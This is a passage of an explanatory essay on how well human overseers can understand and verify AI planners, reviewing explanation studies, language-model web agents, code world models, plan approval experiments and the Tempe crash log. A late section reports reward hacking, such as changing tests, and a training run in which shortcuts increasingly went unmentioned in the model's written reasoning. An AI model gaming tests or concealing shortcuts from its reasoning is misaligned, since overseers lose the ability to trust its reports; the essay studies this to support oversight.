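Researchers can also describe expected outcomes in words. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, designed a system that answers questions of the form "why this and not that?" In their example, an agent crosses a grid with forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right to the wall and then up.

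The system first builds a policy that follows the user's suggestion:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the agent's learned value for action $a$ in state $s$. $Q_I$ is a bonus for the actions the user asked about, and it fades with distance from the current state. The agent can therefore still avoid an absurd move, and it gradually returns to its usual behaviour. The system then simulates both policies with a model of the environment and translates the predicted states into concepts such as "next to the monster". Its answer lists the consequences that differ between the two policies.

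In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. The survey measured only preference and did not apply any of the three tests. People may have preferred whole-policy explanations because the example used a simple grid, where the best next move was usually obvious.

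Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well people could predict an agent's actions. The agent had no planner and had learned to reach a green square while avoiding dangerous objects. Alongside the agent, they trained a separate network for each source of reward to estimate how strongly that source affects each state. To explain a move, the system generates the agent's path and the path the user expected, then compares the average influence of each source along the two paths. For example, it might report that the lower path passes close to dangerous blue obstacles.

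The 81 participants each saw three rounds. The researchers rigged the first so that everybody's prediction was wrong, then checked whether people could predict the agent's direction in the next two:

| What people saw after each round | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Comparison of influences along the two paths | 86% |
| Average expected reward of each path | 67% |
| Map of expected rewards | 63% |
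| Only the correct answer | 55% |

Guessing would give 25%. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant, but each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences between the explanations. The pattern resembles the result of the Tug of War study, in which people who saw only win probabilities had less to say about the agent than people who saw its search tree.

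The comparison of influences helped people predict the agent's behavior, even though it came from networks that the agent did not use. When combined directly, those networks picked the same action as the agent 72% of the time, so the explanations were not entirely faithful to the agent.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested 120 people on an agent that plays StarCraft II, again without a planner. The researchers drew a graph of what affects what in the game. For example, supply depots allow more units, which destroy more of the enemy. Their system learned the size of each effect while the agent trained. When a user asks why the agent built a depot, the explanation gives the immediate effect and the goal it serves.

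After five clips with explanations, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know". The averages out of 16 were:

- 10.9 with the causal explanations
- 10.2 with a more detailed version of them
- 9.0 with explanations that named only a variable the action would probably increase
- 8.5 with no explanation

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so people learned very little from the clips alone. They learned hardly more from an action's immediate effect, and did significantly better only when the explanation linked the action to a goal. Extra detail did not help, and the detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation. This suggests that an overseer needs only a few predicted outcomes that matter to the agent's objective.

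An explainer can search ahead for an agent that doesn't search. In *RACCER* (2023), Gajcin and Dusparic build a tree of an agent's possible futures, using the same kind of selection rule as MCTS, to find a state that the agent could easily reach and in which it would choose the action the user wanted. They report that these explanations helped people understand and predict agents better than an earlier method that generates similar-looking states without checking whether the agent can reach them.

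### Recording what an agent learned to expect

A simulator shows what would happen, which may differ from what the agent has learned to expect. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to find out what the agent itself expected, including where it was wrong. They studied agents that learn a value for each action and take the action with the highest value, without predicting anything when they choose.

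An overseer can't tell what such an agent expects from its values alone. Very different trips can average the same 26 seconds, as with the warehouse robot's two value-equivalent models. Yau and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent has several equally good policies, nobody can reliably recover its intended outcomes from its values after training.

Their solution is to keep a second record during training. Each time the agent updates a value $Q$, it makes a matching update to a "belief map" $H$, which counts how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there:

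$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $a^*$ the best action there. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, and $\gamma$ sets how much later events count. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If both records start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results always gives exactly the agent's value.

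If the warehouse robot's reward is again minus the number of seconds, its map for the short aisle might contain one trip and 0.1 blockages:

$$1 \times (-20) + 0.1 \times (-60) = -26$$

The floor manager could now read the 10% and object to it, even though the robot never planned. A simulator with the correct blockage rate would not have revealed the robot's mistake.

Yau and colleagues show this with blackjack. They trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it had learned to overestimate how likely it was to go bust.

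The guarantee covers only agents that store their values in a table. When neural networks learn $Q$ and $H$, the two can disagree. Yau and colleagues warn that people could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent or assign blame wrongly after an accident. A belief map also adds up visits without recording their order, so a taxi's outward and return journeys overlap. The researchers demonstrated the maps on three small problems and did not test them on people.

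### A readable policy that predicts nothing

People can also follow a policy without predicted outcomes if it is simple enough. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, trained driving policies in the form of small decision trees with a short formula at the end of each branch. On a simulated stretch of a Michigan highway, a tree with 49 parameters performed about as well as a neural network with 862, and neither made an unsafe lane change in ten test drives.

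The researchers then gave 34 people a policy and a set of inputs, and asked them to work out the acceleration and lane change it would output. The policy was a tree, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph, or a neural network. People were more accurate with the trees than with the network. They were also much faster with both the tree and the paragraph, and rated both more interpretable. A picture of the traffic did not significantly help with any of the three.

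So a readable representation can help people predict an agent even without lookahead. But the experiment used a narrow form of the prediction test, since participants had the exact inputs and only had to follow the calculation, not anticipate what the car would do from watching the road.

The same paper includes a rule for landing a spacecraft. When the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction, the rule sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle, plus 0.2. Anyone can calculate the setting, but the rule doesn't show why the multiplier is 2.1 or whether the craft will land safely. A planner's predicted landing would directly address the second question. Readable rules and readable predictions may therefore help with different tests, and Paleja and colleagues measured only one of them.

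### More understanding, more trust?

Understanding and trust did not reliably rise together in these experiments. Madumal and colleagues found that participants' predictions improved but their trust did not change significantly. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study, the explanations that led to the best predictions also got the highest average ratings on everything except trust.

Singh and colleagues did find higher trust, but this isn't clearly good news. Their participants had just watched the agents fail four times, and the researchers had built those agents to fail when anything moved. Someone who understood this should trust them less in a changed kitchen. One of the survey questions asked about "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error reports instead of the agent. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their StarCraft agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which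 case a flat trust score would be the right result.

What an overseer needs is to trust the right decisions. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 20 are bad, and a person approves or rejects each one:

| | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84 |
| Persuasive display | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 96 |
| Informative display | 78 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 84 |

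People shown the persuasive display trust the agent more and approve four more bad actions. With the informative display, they approve eight fewer bad actions, but the same number of actions overall. Researchers who compared the displays by asking people how much they trust the agent could easily choose the wrong one.

### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study that gives people a planner and a reactive policy for the same task and measures how well they understand each. The existing experiments mostly compare different displays of one agent:

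| Study | Test of legibility | Did the agent plan when it acted? | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Saying why it failed | No | Higher |
| Rosen and colleagues | Finding an error | Yes, it planned the path beforehand | Not measured |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Predicting its actions | No | No clear gain |
| Madumal and colleagues | Predicting its actions | No | No significant change |
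| Paleja and colleagues | Predicting its actions by calculation | No | Not measured |
| van der Waa and colleagues | None, only preference | No | Not measured |

In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether people allow for habit when they interpret another person's behaviour, or treat every action as planned. Overseers could mistake a reactive agent's actions for planned ones, so experimenters should ask participants whether they think the agent planned.

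Researchers could use the warehouse robot for a direct comparison. They could train a neural network to copy the planner's choices until the two almost always agree, so that differences in participants' understanding don't come from differences in behaviour. One group would see the planner's predicted times, blockage risks and rejected routes, a second would see the network's action probabilities, and a third would see a small decision tree that also copies the planner.

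A fourth group would oversee the network but be shown the planner's predictions as the explanation for the network's choices. If both agents choose the same aisle for the same reasons, this group has the same information as the first and should do equally well. The researchers would therefore also need a network that sometimes picks an aisle because of the lighting. People who read the planner's predictions would confidently give the wrong reason for those choices. This would separate the benefit of a readable display from the benefit of one that shows what determined the choice.

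Every participant would first predict the robot's choice in new situations. They would then name a change that would have reversed a decision, and the researchers would check the answer by making that change and running the agent again. Finally, they would approve or reject decisions before the robot moved. Some decisions would contain known faults, such as a 10% blockage estimate that should be 50%, or a missing route. Most would be sound, so that nobody could score well by rejecting everything. All groups should have the same time, and only some participants should know the warehouse.

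Trust has to be measured with a separate task. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants first describe agents' strategies and then choose between agents for a given job, which shows whether their trust is well placed. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) studies a setting closer to an overseer's work, in which a person has to decide when to stop an agent and take control.

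The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a planner that uses latent states, to see whether participants do any better with its display than with the network's probabilities.

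## Are plans written by language models easier to check?

A language model can write its plans and predictions in ordinary words or code, so people can read them without a decoder or a probe. But readers can't easily tell from fluent wording whether a prediction is right or whether the agent acts on the plan.

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an assistant to order a new battery for the robot. The assistant might show any of these:

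- **A step list:** "Search for the battery, add it to the basket, pay."
- **A prediction:** "Clicking 'Buy now' will charge the company card and ship the battery to the old depot."
- **Written reasoning**, which the model produces before its answer: "The cheaper battery has the right voltage, so I'll take that one."

People call all of these planning, but only the prediction describes what an action would lead to. The agent looks ahead in the strict sense only if it predicts the results of several actions and compares them. The manager could catch the wrong address by reading the prediction, but the step list would look fine.

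### Predicting web pages in words

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent called WebDreamer that does look ahead in this sense. They wanted it to consider several actions on a website without trying them out, because some actions, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo. At each step:

1. A language model looks at a screenshot, proposes several actions and drops any that seem irrelevant.
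2. For each remaining action, a model writes a short description of what would change on the page.
3. A model rates each predicted outcome as 1 (task complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (wrong), and the agent averages the ratings over several simulations.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that results, and starts again.

This is model predictive control with sentences in place of states. In one example, the agent chooses between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. It clicks "Electronics", which has a score of 0.8.

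A person can read the predicted pages and object to any of them, but the score is less informative because it averages several ratings. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.8, and so do 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. In the second case, one simulation in five went wrong. Someone approving a payment would want to know that, so a display should show the separate ratings.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent on three sets of web tasks. They also varied the model that writes the predictions:

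| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, predictions by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, predictions by a small general model | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, the same small model trained to predict web pages | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search that tries actions on the site itself | 26.2% | Not feasible | Not feasible |

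These success rates are low by current standards because the models date from 2024. The samples are also small. Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks, so the gain from 20.2% to 25.0% is five tasks.

The comparison suggests that the predictions affect what the agent does. On two of the three task sets, the agent did slightly worse with the small general model's predictions than with none. In another test, Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had a model rate the proposed actions directly, and most of the improvement over the reactive agent disappeared.

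However, success rates don't measure how often the predictions come true. A reader can check a prediction by waiting for the page to load, but that is too late if the action was a payment. Before the action, the reader can only judge whether the prediction sounds right for that website.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. WebDreamer prompts its language model for a concise description of an action's effects. If "Buy now" also starts a monthly subscription and the description leaves this out, everything in it may still be true. Nothing in the text would show that something is missing, whereas a refinery display has a field for each variable, so an operator can see when a value is absent. Longer descriptions may not solve this, since GPT-4o's predictions already included irrelevant details, such as changes to the page's address.

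WebDreamer also works best when it looks only one action ahead. With two or three, it still beats the reactive agent, but by less. To look further, the model has to choose actions on a page that it has only predicted, and it tends to choose helpful-sounding ones that the page doesn't offer. The predicted outcomes of different actions then start to look alike, because they all seem to go fairly well. This is also bad for an overseer, who can't tell from the text that a button is invented.

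The tree-search agent in the table visits real pages instead of predicting them, so its tree is a record of what happened, which is better evidence than a prediction. But the agent has to take the actions to get this record, then reset the site to undo them. That works in a sandbox like VisualWebArena but not in a real online shop.

### World models written as code

Code has an advantage over prose because people can run it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a description of a game's rules and five recorded games of random moves, then writes the rules as a Python program. The program has separate functions for listing the legal moves, applying a move, deciding whether the game is over and awarding the result. MCTS then uses this program to run 1,000 simulations per move, so the language model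 doesn't choose the moves itself.

The recorded games also provide tests. For each move, the software checks whether the program produces the same next state, legal moves and reward. If a test fails, the language model receives the error message and rewrites the program. This continues until every test passes or the model runs out of attempts.

Lehrach and colleagues report that the method produced correct programs for five games with no hidden information, including a new variant of chess. MCTS played about as well with these programs as with the real rules, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose moves directly.

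Games with hidden information also need a function that guesses what a player can't see, such as the opponent's cards. The results for these games were more mixed:

| Game | Rule tests passed, recorded games | Rule tests passed, new games | Hidden-information tests passed, new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% | 54% |
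| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Hand of war | 100% | 98% | 94% |

The model used all 500 of its attempts and still did not get the rules of gin rummy right. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the poor result to the game's multi-stage scoring. Elsewhere, their paper gives 84% and 79% for the rules of gin rummy.

A guess about hidden cards passes the tests if it fits everything the player has seen, which makes it possible but not necessarily likely. A program could pass every test and still guess far too often that the opponent has a strong hand, which would distort the search.

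Passing every test is even weaker evidence when the hidden information stays hidden after the game ends. In that case, the bargaining program passed all the tests from its recorded games but only 67% of the tests from new games.

People can examine such a program in ways that are impossible with a latent world model. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on getting smaller models to write these programs, lists the functions that each one must contain, including one that returns each player's payoff at the end of a game. Someone who suspects that a program mishandles draws could set up a drawn position, call this function and check the payoffs. If the Tug of War agent's model had been a program, its developers could have searched for any line that raises a base's health and deleted it.

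The value function is harder to check. Gemini can also write one as code, but there are no recorded correct values to test it against, so Lehrach and colleagues generate several and keep the one that wins a tournament. A person could read how the program calculates a value of 0.7 and still not be able to tell whether 0.7 is right. MCTS still chooses the move, and its visit counts and averages remain difficult to interpret.

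### A rule missing from the program

Tests on random games can miss a rule that matters mainly when the players are competent. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates this with a small game that uses a tiebreak on material when play reaches a length limit. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of random games but about half the games between competent players.

If the written rules omit the tiebreak, so does the language model's program. That program can still pass every test, and it is right about at least 98% of the states that the planner visits. But a planner using such a program scored 0.404 per game against an opponent with the real rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the real rules, the score was 0.495, so the missing rule lowered it by 0.091.

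Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the risk:

$$\text{danger} = C\,(1-r)^N$$

$C$ is how much the missing rule worsens play, $r$ is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and $N$ is the number of random games in the test. $(1-r)^N$ is the chance that none of those games triggers it. With $r = 0.025$, a test of five games would miss the tiebreak $0.975^5 = 88\%$ of the time, and a test of 100 games would miss it 8% of the time. The danger is therefore 0.080 with five games and 0.007 with 100.

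A failed test doesn't necessarily lead to a correct program, though. The GPT-5 family models in these experiments coded the rules they were given but did not work out the missing rule from examples, even ones chosen to show it. Adding the rule to the description worked better.

This is a good argument for having a person review the description and the program. Someone who knows the game might notice that the tiebreak is missing, just as the floor manager noticed the wrong blockage rate. A reviewer who knows only the description would miss the problem, because the program matches the description exactly.

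Better tests can also help. Aguilar Martín built another game, Beacon, in which a faulty function for guessing hidden information passes all 8,156 checks from random play and then loses every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a trusted planner exposed the fault, with 4 mismatches in 8,190 checks. But the trusted planner had the correct rules, and an overseer in an unfamiliar setting may have no such planner.

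Games also have exact rules that fit into a short program. The behavior of customers, suppliers or a busy warehouse would be much harder to write down, and a readable program could leave out much of it.

### Approving a list of steps

Users of an assistant are more likely to see a plan written as a list of steps than as a program. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people review such lists. The study's assistant, based on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then turned each main step into an action, such as a bank transfer, in a simulated environment.

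The 248 participants each worked through six everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the assistant's original plans were flawed and three were correct.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a lower-rated one. Participants were right 50% of the time. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also have scored 50%.

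The results for the 63 people who could neither edit nor intervene show how little their trust depended on the plan:

| Task | Original plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change some alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
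| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step. The software carries out only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. The tutorial had explained the format, but anyone who read the plan as ordinary English would think it covered everything.

The Japan plan had no flaws, but when the assistant later had to select an itinerary, it usually picked one that didn't match the request.

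These cases also show a problem with the scoring. People were marked wrong for trusting the credit card plan, which usually worked, and right for trusting the Japan plan, which nearly always failed. The 50% therefore measures how often people recognised a good plan, not how often they could foresee the result.

Letting people edit the plans did not help much. Success in the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, but edits made the three correct plans worse on average. Checking the actions during execution was more useful for the trip to Japan, where it raised success from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor checking actions significantly changed the success rate, and doing both was more mentally demanding.

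Participants saw no predicted outcomes, so the study doesn't show whether lookahead would have helped. A prediction that only one exchange would go through might have alerted them to the problem. That prediction would have to be based on how the software actually behaves, for example in a trial run with a test account. A language model predicting from the plan's wording would probably predict that both exchanges would go through, as most participants apparently expected.

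The study also roughly measures whether an agent carries out a good plan. In the group with no involvement, the assistant's actions matched the correct sequence 95% of the time for the alarms and 98% for the flights, but only 5% for Japan. Over the whole study, about a third of tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

Software could compare each action with the approved steps and stop the agent if it does something else. That would catch an unplanned payment, but not the mistake in the Japan task, because selecting an itinerary was one of the approved steps. An overseer would need to approve the particular itinerary. He and colleagues made this kind of check possible for the participants who could intervene by showing them each action and its details before it ran.

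GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But stronger models may also write more convincing plans, so people might not be any better at spotting the mistakes that remain. The participants had only small bonuses at stake, and might have read more carefully if they had been risking their own money.

### Does the text determine the action?

How closely the text is tied to the agent's actions depends on the design. When MCTS searches a program, the program's outputs produce the numbers that decide the move. In WebDreamer, a language model rates the predicted outcomes and the agent follows the ratings, but nobody can see how the model turns a paragraph into a score such as 0.5. When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the connection is looser because the answer can also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

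In the battery example, the assistant might write that it chose the cheaper battery for its voltage, even though it would have picked whichever battery came first on the page. The manager could test this by reordering the page. They could also edit the reasoning to say that the voltage is wrong and have the model continue from there. If the model still chooses the same battery, the voltage probably didn't determine its choice. This is the same kind of test as removing a limit from a predictive controller and solving again.

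A model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model can't complete the task without it, according to a Google DeepMind paper discussed by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model may be able to pick a battery without writing anything down, but a long calculation is harder to do that way, so the steps written for the calculation are better evidence of how the model got its answer.

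This protection is weaker if a model can do the necessary work while controlling how it writes its reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. People didn't know this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A high score shows that a model can control its written reasoning when asked, but not that it hides anything in normal use.

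Training can also unintentionally cause a model's text to stop matching its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

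| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, although it appeared from the solutions to be growing. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

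At the end of that run, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning, so an overseer who read it would have caught many of them. But the overseer would have needed to inspect the solutions to find the rest, or to discover that the share appearing in the reasoning was changing.

Step lists and predictions could also become less accurate if engineers trained agents on whether people approve them, because training would favour text that gets approved, whether or not it is accurate. Predictions have an advantage because engineers can train them on what happens next. Gu and colleagues trained their small model on 3.1 million web interactions, using descriptions of how each page actually changed. Another language model wrote these descriptions by comparing screenshots, so they may contain errors, but they did not depend on an overseer's approval.

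## What can an overseer verify from a plan?

Suppose the warehouse robot can't move until the floor manager approves its plan. The screen shows the route through the short aisle, the 10% chance of a blockage, and the expected times of 26 and 30 seconds. The manager could check seven things, and a bad plan can pass any of them:

| Check | What the manager needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
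| The planner compared the options correctly | The scores and the rule for choosing | Whether the scores are right |
| The predicted states obey known rules | Readable states, and rules that always hold | Errors that break no rule |
| Earlier predictions came true | A log of predictions and outcomes | New situations, and options the robot never took |
| The plan stays within the constraints | A list of limits | Anything the model fails to predict |
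| The objective is the intended one | A clear idea of what the warehouse wants | What a planner will do to satisfy it |
| No important option or side effect is missing | Knowledge from outside the plan | Whatever nobody thought of |
| The value after the last step is sound | Some way to judge where the plan ends | Events even further ahead |

### Checks that software can repeat

The easiest check is to repeat the comparison. The short aisle's 26 seconds is less than the long aisle's 30, so the planner followed its own rule. Lam and colleagues call a search tree a "sound certificate of the decision" in this sense, because the Tug of War agent's purchase follows from the numbers in its tree. But a sound certificate can be almost useless for judging the decision. At one point, the agent gave all its top purchases a 100% chance of winning. Anyone could confirm that it picked a purchase with the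 highest value, but the values were no reason to choose that purchase over the other top ones.

This check even works on planners with unreadable latent states, since software can confirm that one distance is smaller than another.

People need to be able to read the predicted states to check them against known rules, as they could when they noticed the Tug of War bases gaining health. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang and colleagues list common faults in generated worlds, such as objects that vanish without cause and scenes whose geometry drifts over a long rollout. The same action can also have different visible consequences at different times, which nobody would notice from watching a single predicted video. Many errors break no rule. For example, blockage rates of 10% and 50% are both possible, so an overseer can't tell from the rules alone whether a prediction of either is wrong.

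Software can also check each state the planner predicted against the warehouse's limits, but it can't check what happens between those states. If the planner predicts the robot's position once a second and the robot travels at 2 metres per second, the robot could hit a post between two predicted positions that both pass the check.

Predicting an average causes a similar problem. Suppose a worker in the middle of the aisle is equally likely to step left or right, and the model predicts only the average position, the middle. A route along the left wall avoids that position, but half the time the worker will step into the route. A constraint multiplier wouldn't reveal this, because the controller calculates it from the same prediction.

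### Comparing old predictions with what happened

If the planner predicted a 10% risk of meeting a pallet on each of 200 trips through the short aisle, and the robot met one on 100 of them, the estimate was clearly wrong. Checking an estimate for a rare event takes far more data. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions.

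A million miles without a failure is fairly weak evidence that a self-driving car fails less than once per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of completing a million miles without a failure. It takes about three million failure-free miles to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, because $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. Conditions can also change, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

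A log also covers only the options the robot took. If the long aisle takes 22 seconds instead of 30, the robot will keep choosing the short one and never record the mistake. The manager can therefore find overrated options in the log, but not underrated ones.

### Objectives, omissions and what comes next

An objective can look right and match past experience, yet fail once a planner optimises it. Suppose the warehouse's managers try to reduce near misses by adding a penalty for each one that the aisle sensors are likely to record. In the old data, recorded near misses closely track real ones. But the planner can now reduce the penalty by sending the robot down an aisle with a broken sensor, where near misses go unrecorded.

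This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable when a system with strong planning abilities pursues it. The manager should therefore look at the plans that score highest on the objective, as well as the formula.

Plans can also leave things out, as WebDreamer's written predictions can. If the robot plans to wait in front of a fire door and its model has no variable for fire doors, an overseer will object only if they are already thinking about fire doors. It probably helps to write down the obvious options and risks before looking at the plan, much as reviewers do in after-action review.

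The plan also has to end at some point. Suppose the robot's next job is 15 seconds from where the short aisle comes out and 8 seconds from where the long one does. Over both jobs, the short aisle takes 26 + 15 = 41 seconds and the long one 30 + 8 = 38. A planner that stops at the packing station, and gives both end points the same value, picks the short aisle even though it is slower overall. The manager can test for this by extending the horizon and seeing whether the choice changes. But a longer plan depends on predictions further ahead, which are usually less accurate.

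### How errors grow with the horizon

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted state and the real one after $t$ steps. Suppose the model's error in a single step is never more than $\varepsilon$, and the real system multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $L$ per step. At each step the old error grows by a factor of up to $L$, and the model adds a new one:

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

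If the planner starts from the correct state, the error after $H$ steps is therefore at most

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

With a one-step error of 1 centimetre, the bound is:

| $L$ | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 cm | 9 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.1 | 6 cm | 57 cm |
| 1.5 | 13 cm | 66 m |

$L$ is below 1 and old errors fade in a system that settles on its own, such as a room that slowly returns to the outside temperature. Even a very good model soon becomes useless where small differences grow, as when a robot either just clears a pallet or clips it. These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel.

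A controller that replans at every step depends mostly on its early predictions being right, while a manager who approves a whole plan relies on every prediction in it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar bound for probabilities. Suppose someone proves that a plan is safe for $n$ steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

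$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 100 steps, this is 90% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, but 37% if $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The formula assumes that $\varepsilon$ applies at each step no matter how the previous steps turned out. Without that assumption, the guarantee drops to $1 - n\varepsilon$, which is zero for 100 steps when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

### Why the best-looking plan deserves extra suspicion

Suppose a planner has 100 equally good plans and scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan picked at random would have the right score on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score. Because the plans are equally good, this is the plan whose score is most overestimated, by about 2.5 on average.

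The gap grows slowly with the number of plans. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap is about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 plans, $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000 and $3.9\sigma$ for 10,000. For $n$ plans, it is never more than $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis.

Real plans differ in quality, so the winner usually has some merit. If the true values of the 100 plans also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores about 3.5 above the average plan, and half of that is real and half is error. The planner is right to choose it, but a manager who approved it because it scored above 3 would get a plan worth only about 1.8.

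The choice itself can be wrong when a few plans have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose one plan in 100 exploits a fault in the model that makes it look better than any plan that doesn't. An engineer who inspects random plans will find the fault in only 1% of them and may decide that the model is good enough. But a planner that considers 100 plans has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of including at least one that exploits the fault, and will then choose such a plan. With 1,000 plans, this is almost certain.

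An error rate measured on ordinary plans can therefore be far too low for the plans that the planner selects. This also undermines the bounds on error growth if engineers measured $\varepsilon$ on ordinary data. Engineers should test the selected plans. They can also score the selected plan again with a second model. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first model's, the new score is right on average, because the planner didn't select the plan for the second model's errors. However, models trained on the same data may share mistakes.

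### What the log in Tempe showed

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. A test driver in the car was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The system predicted a path for each object it detected and changed the car's route if the two would cross. It also logged these predictions, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct the last few seconds in its 2019 accident report:

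| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
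| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started predicting from scratch. It never predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A reader of the log can find both faults without knowing how the system recognises objects.

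The comparison of paths was correct for most of this time. According to the predictions, nothing would enter the car's lane, so the car had no reason to brake. Someone who checked only the arithmetic and the constraints would have approved the plan until about a second and a half before the crash.

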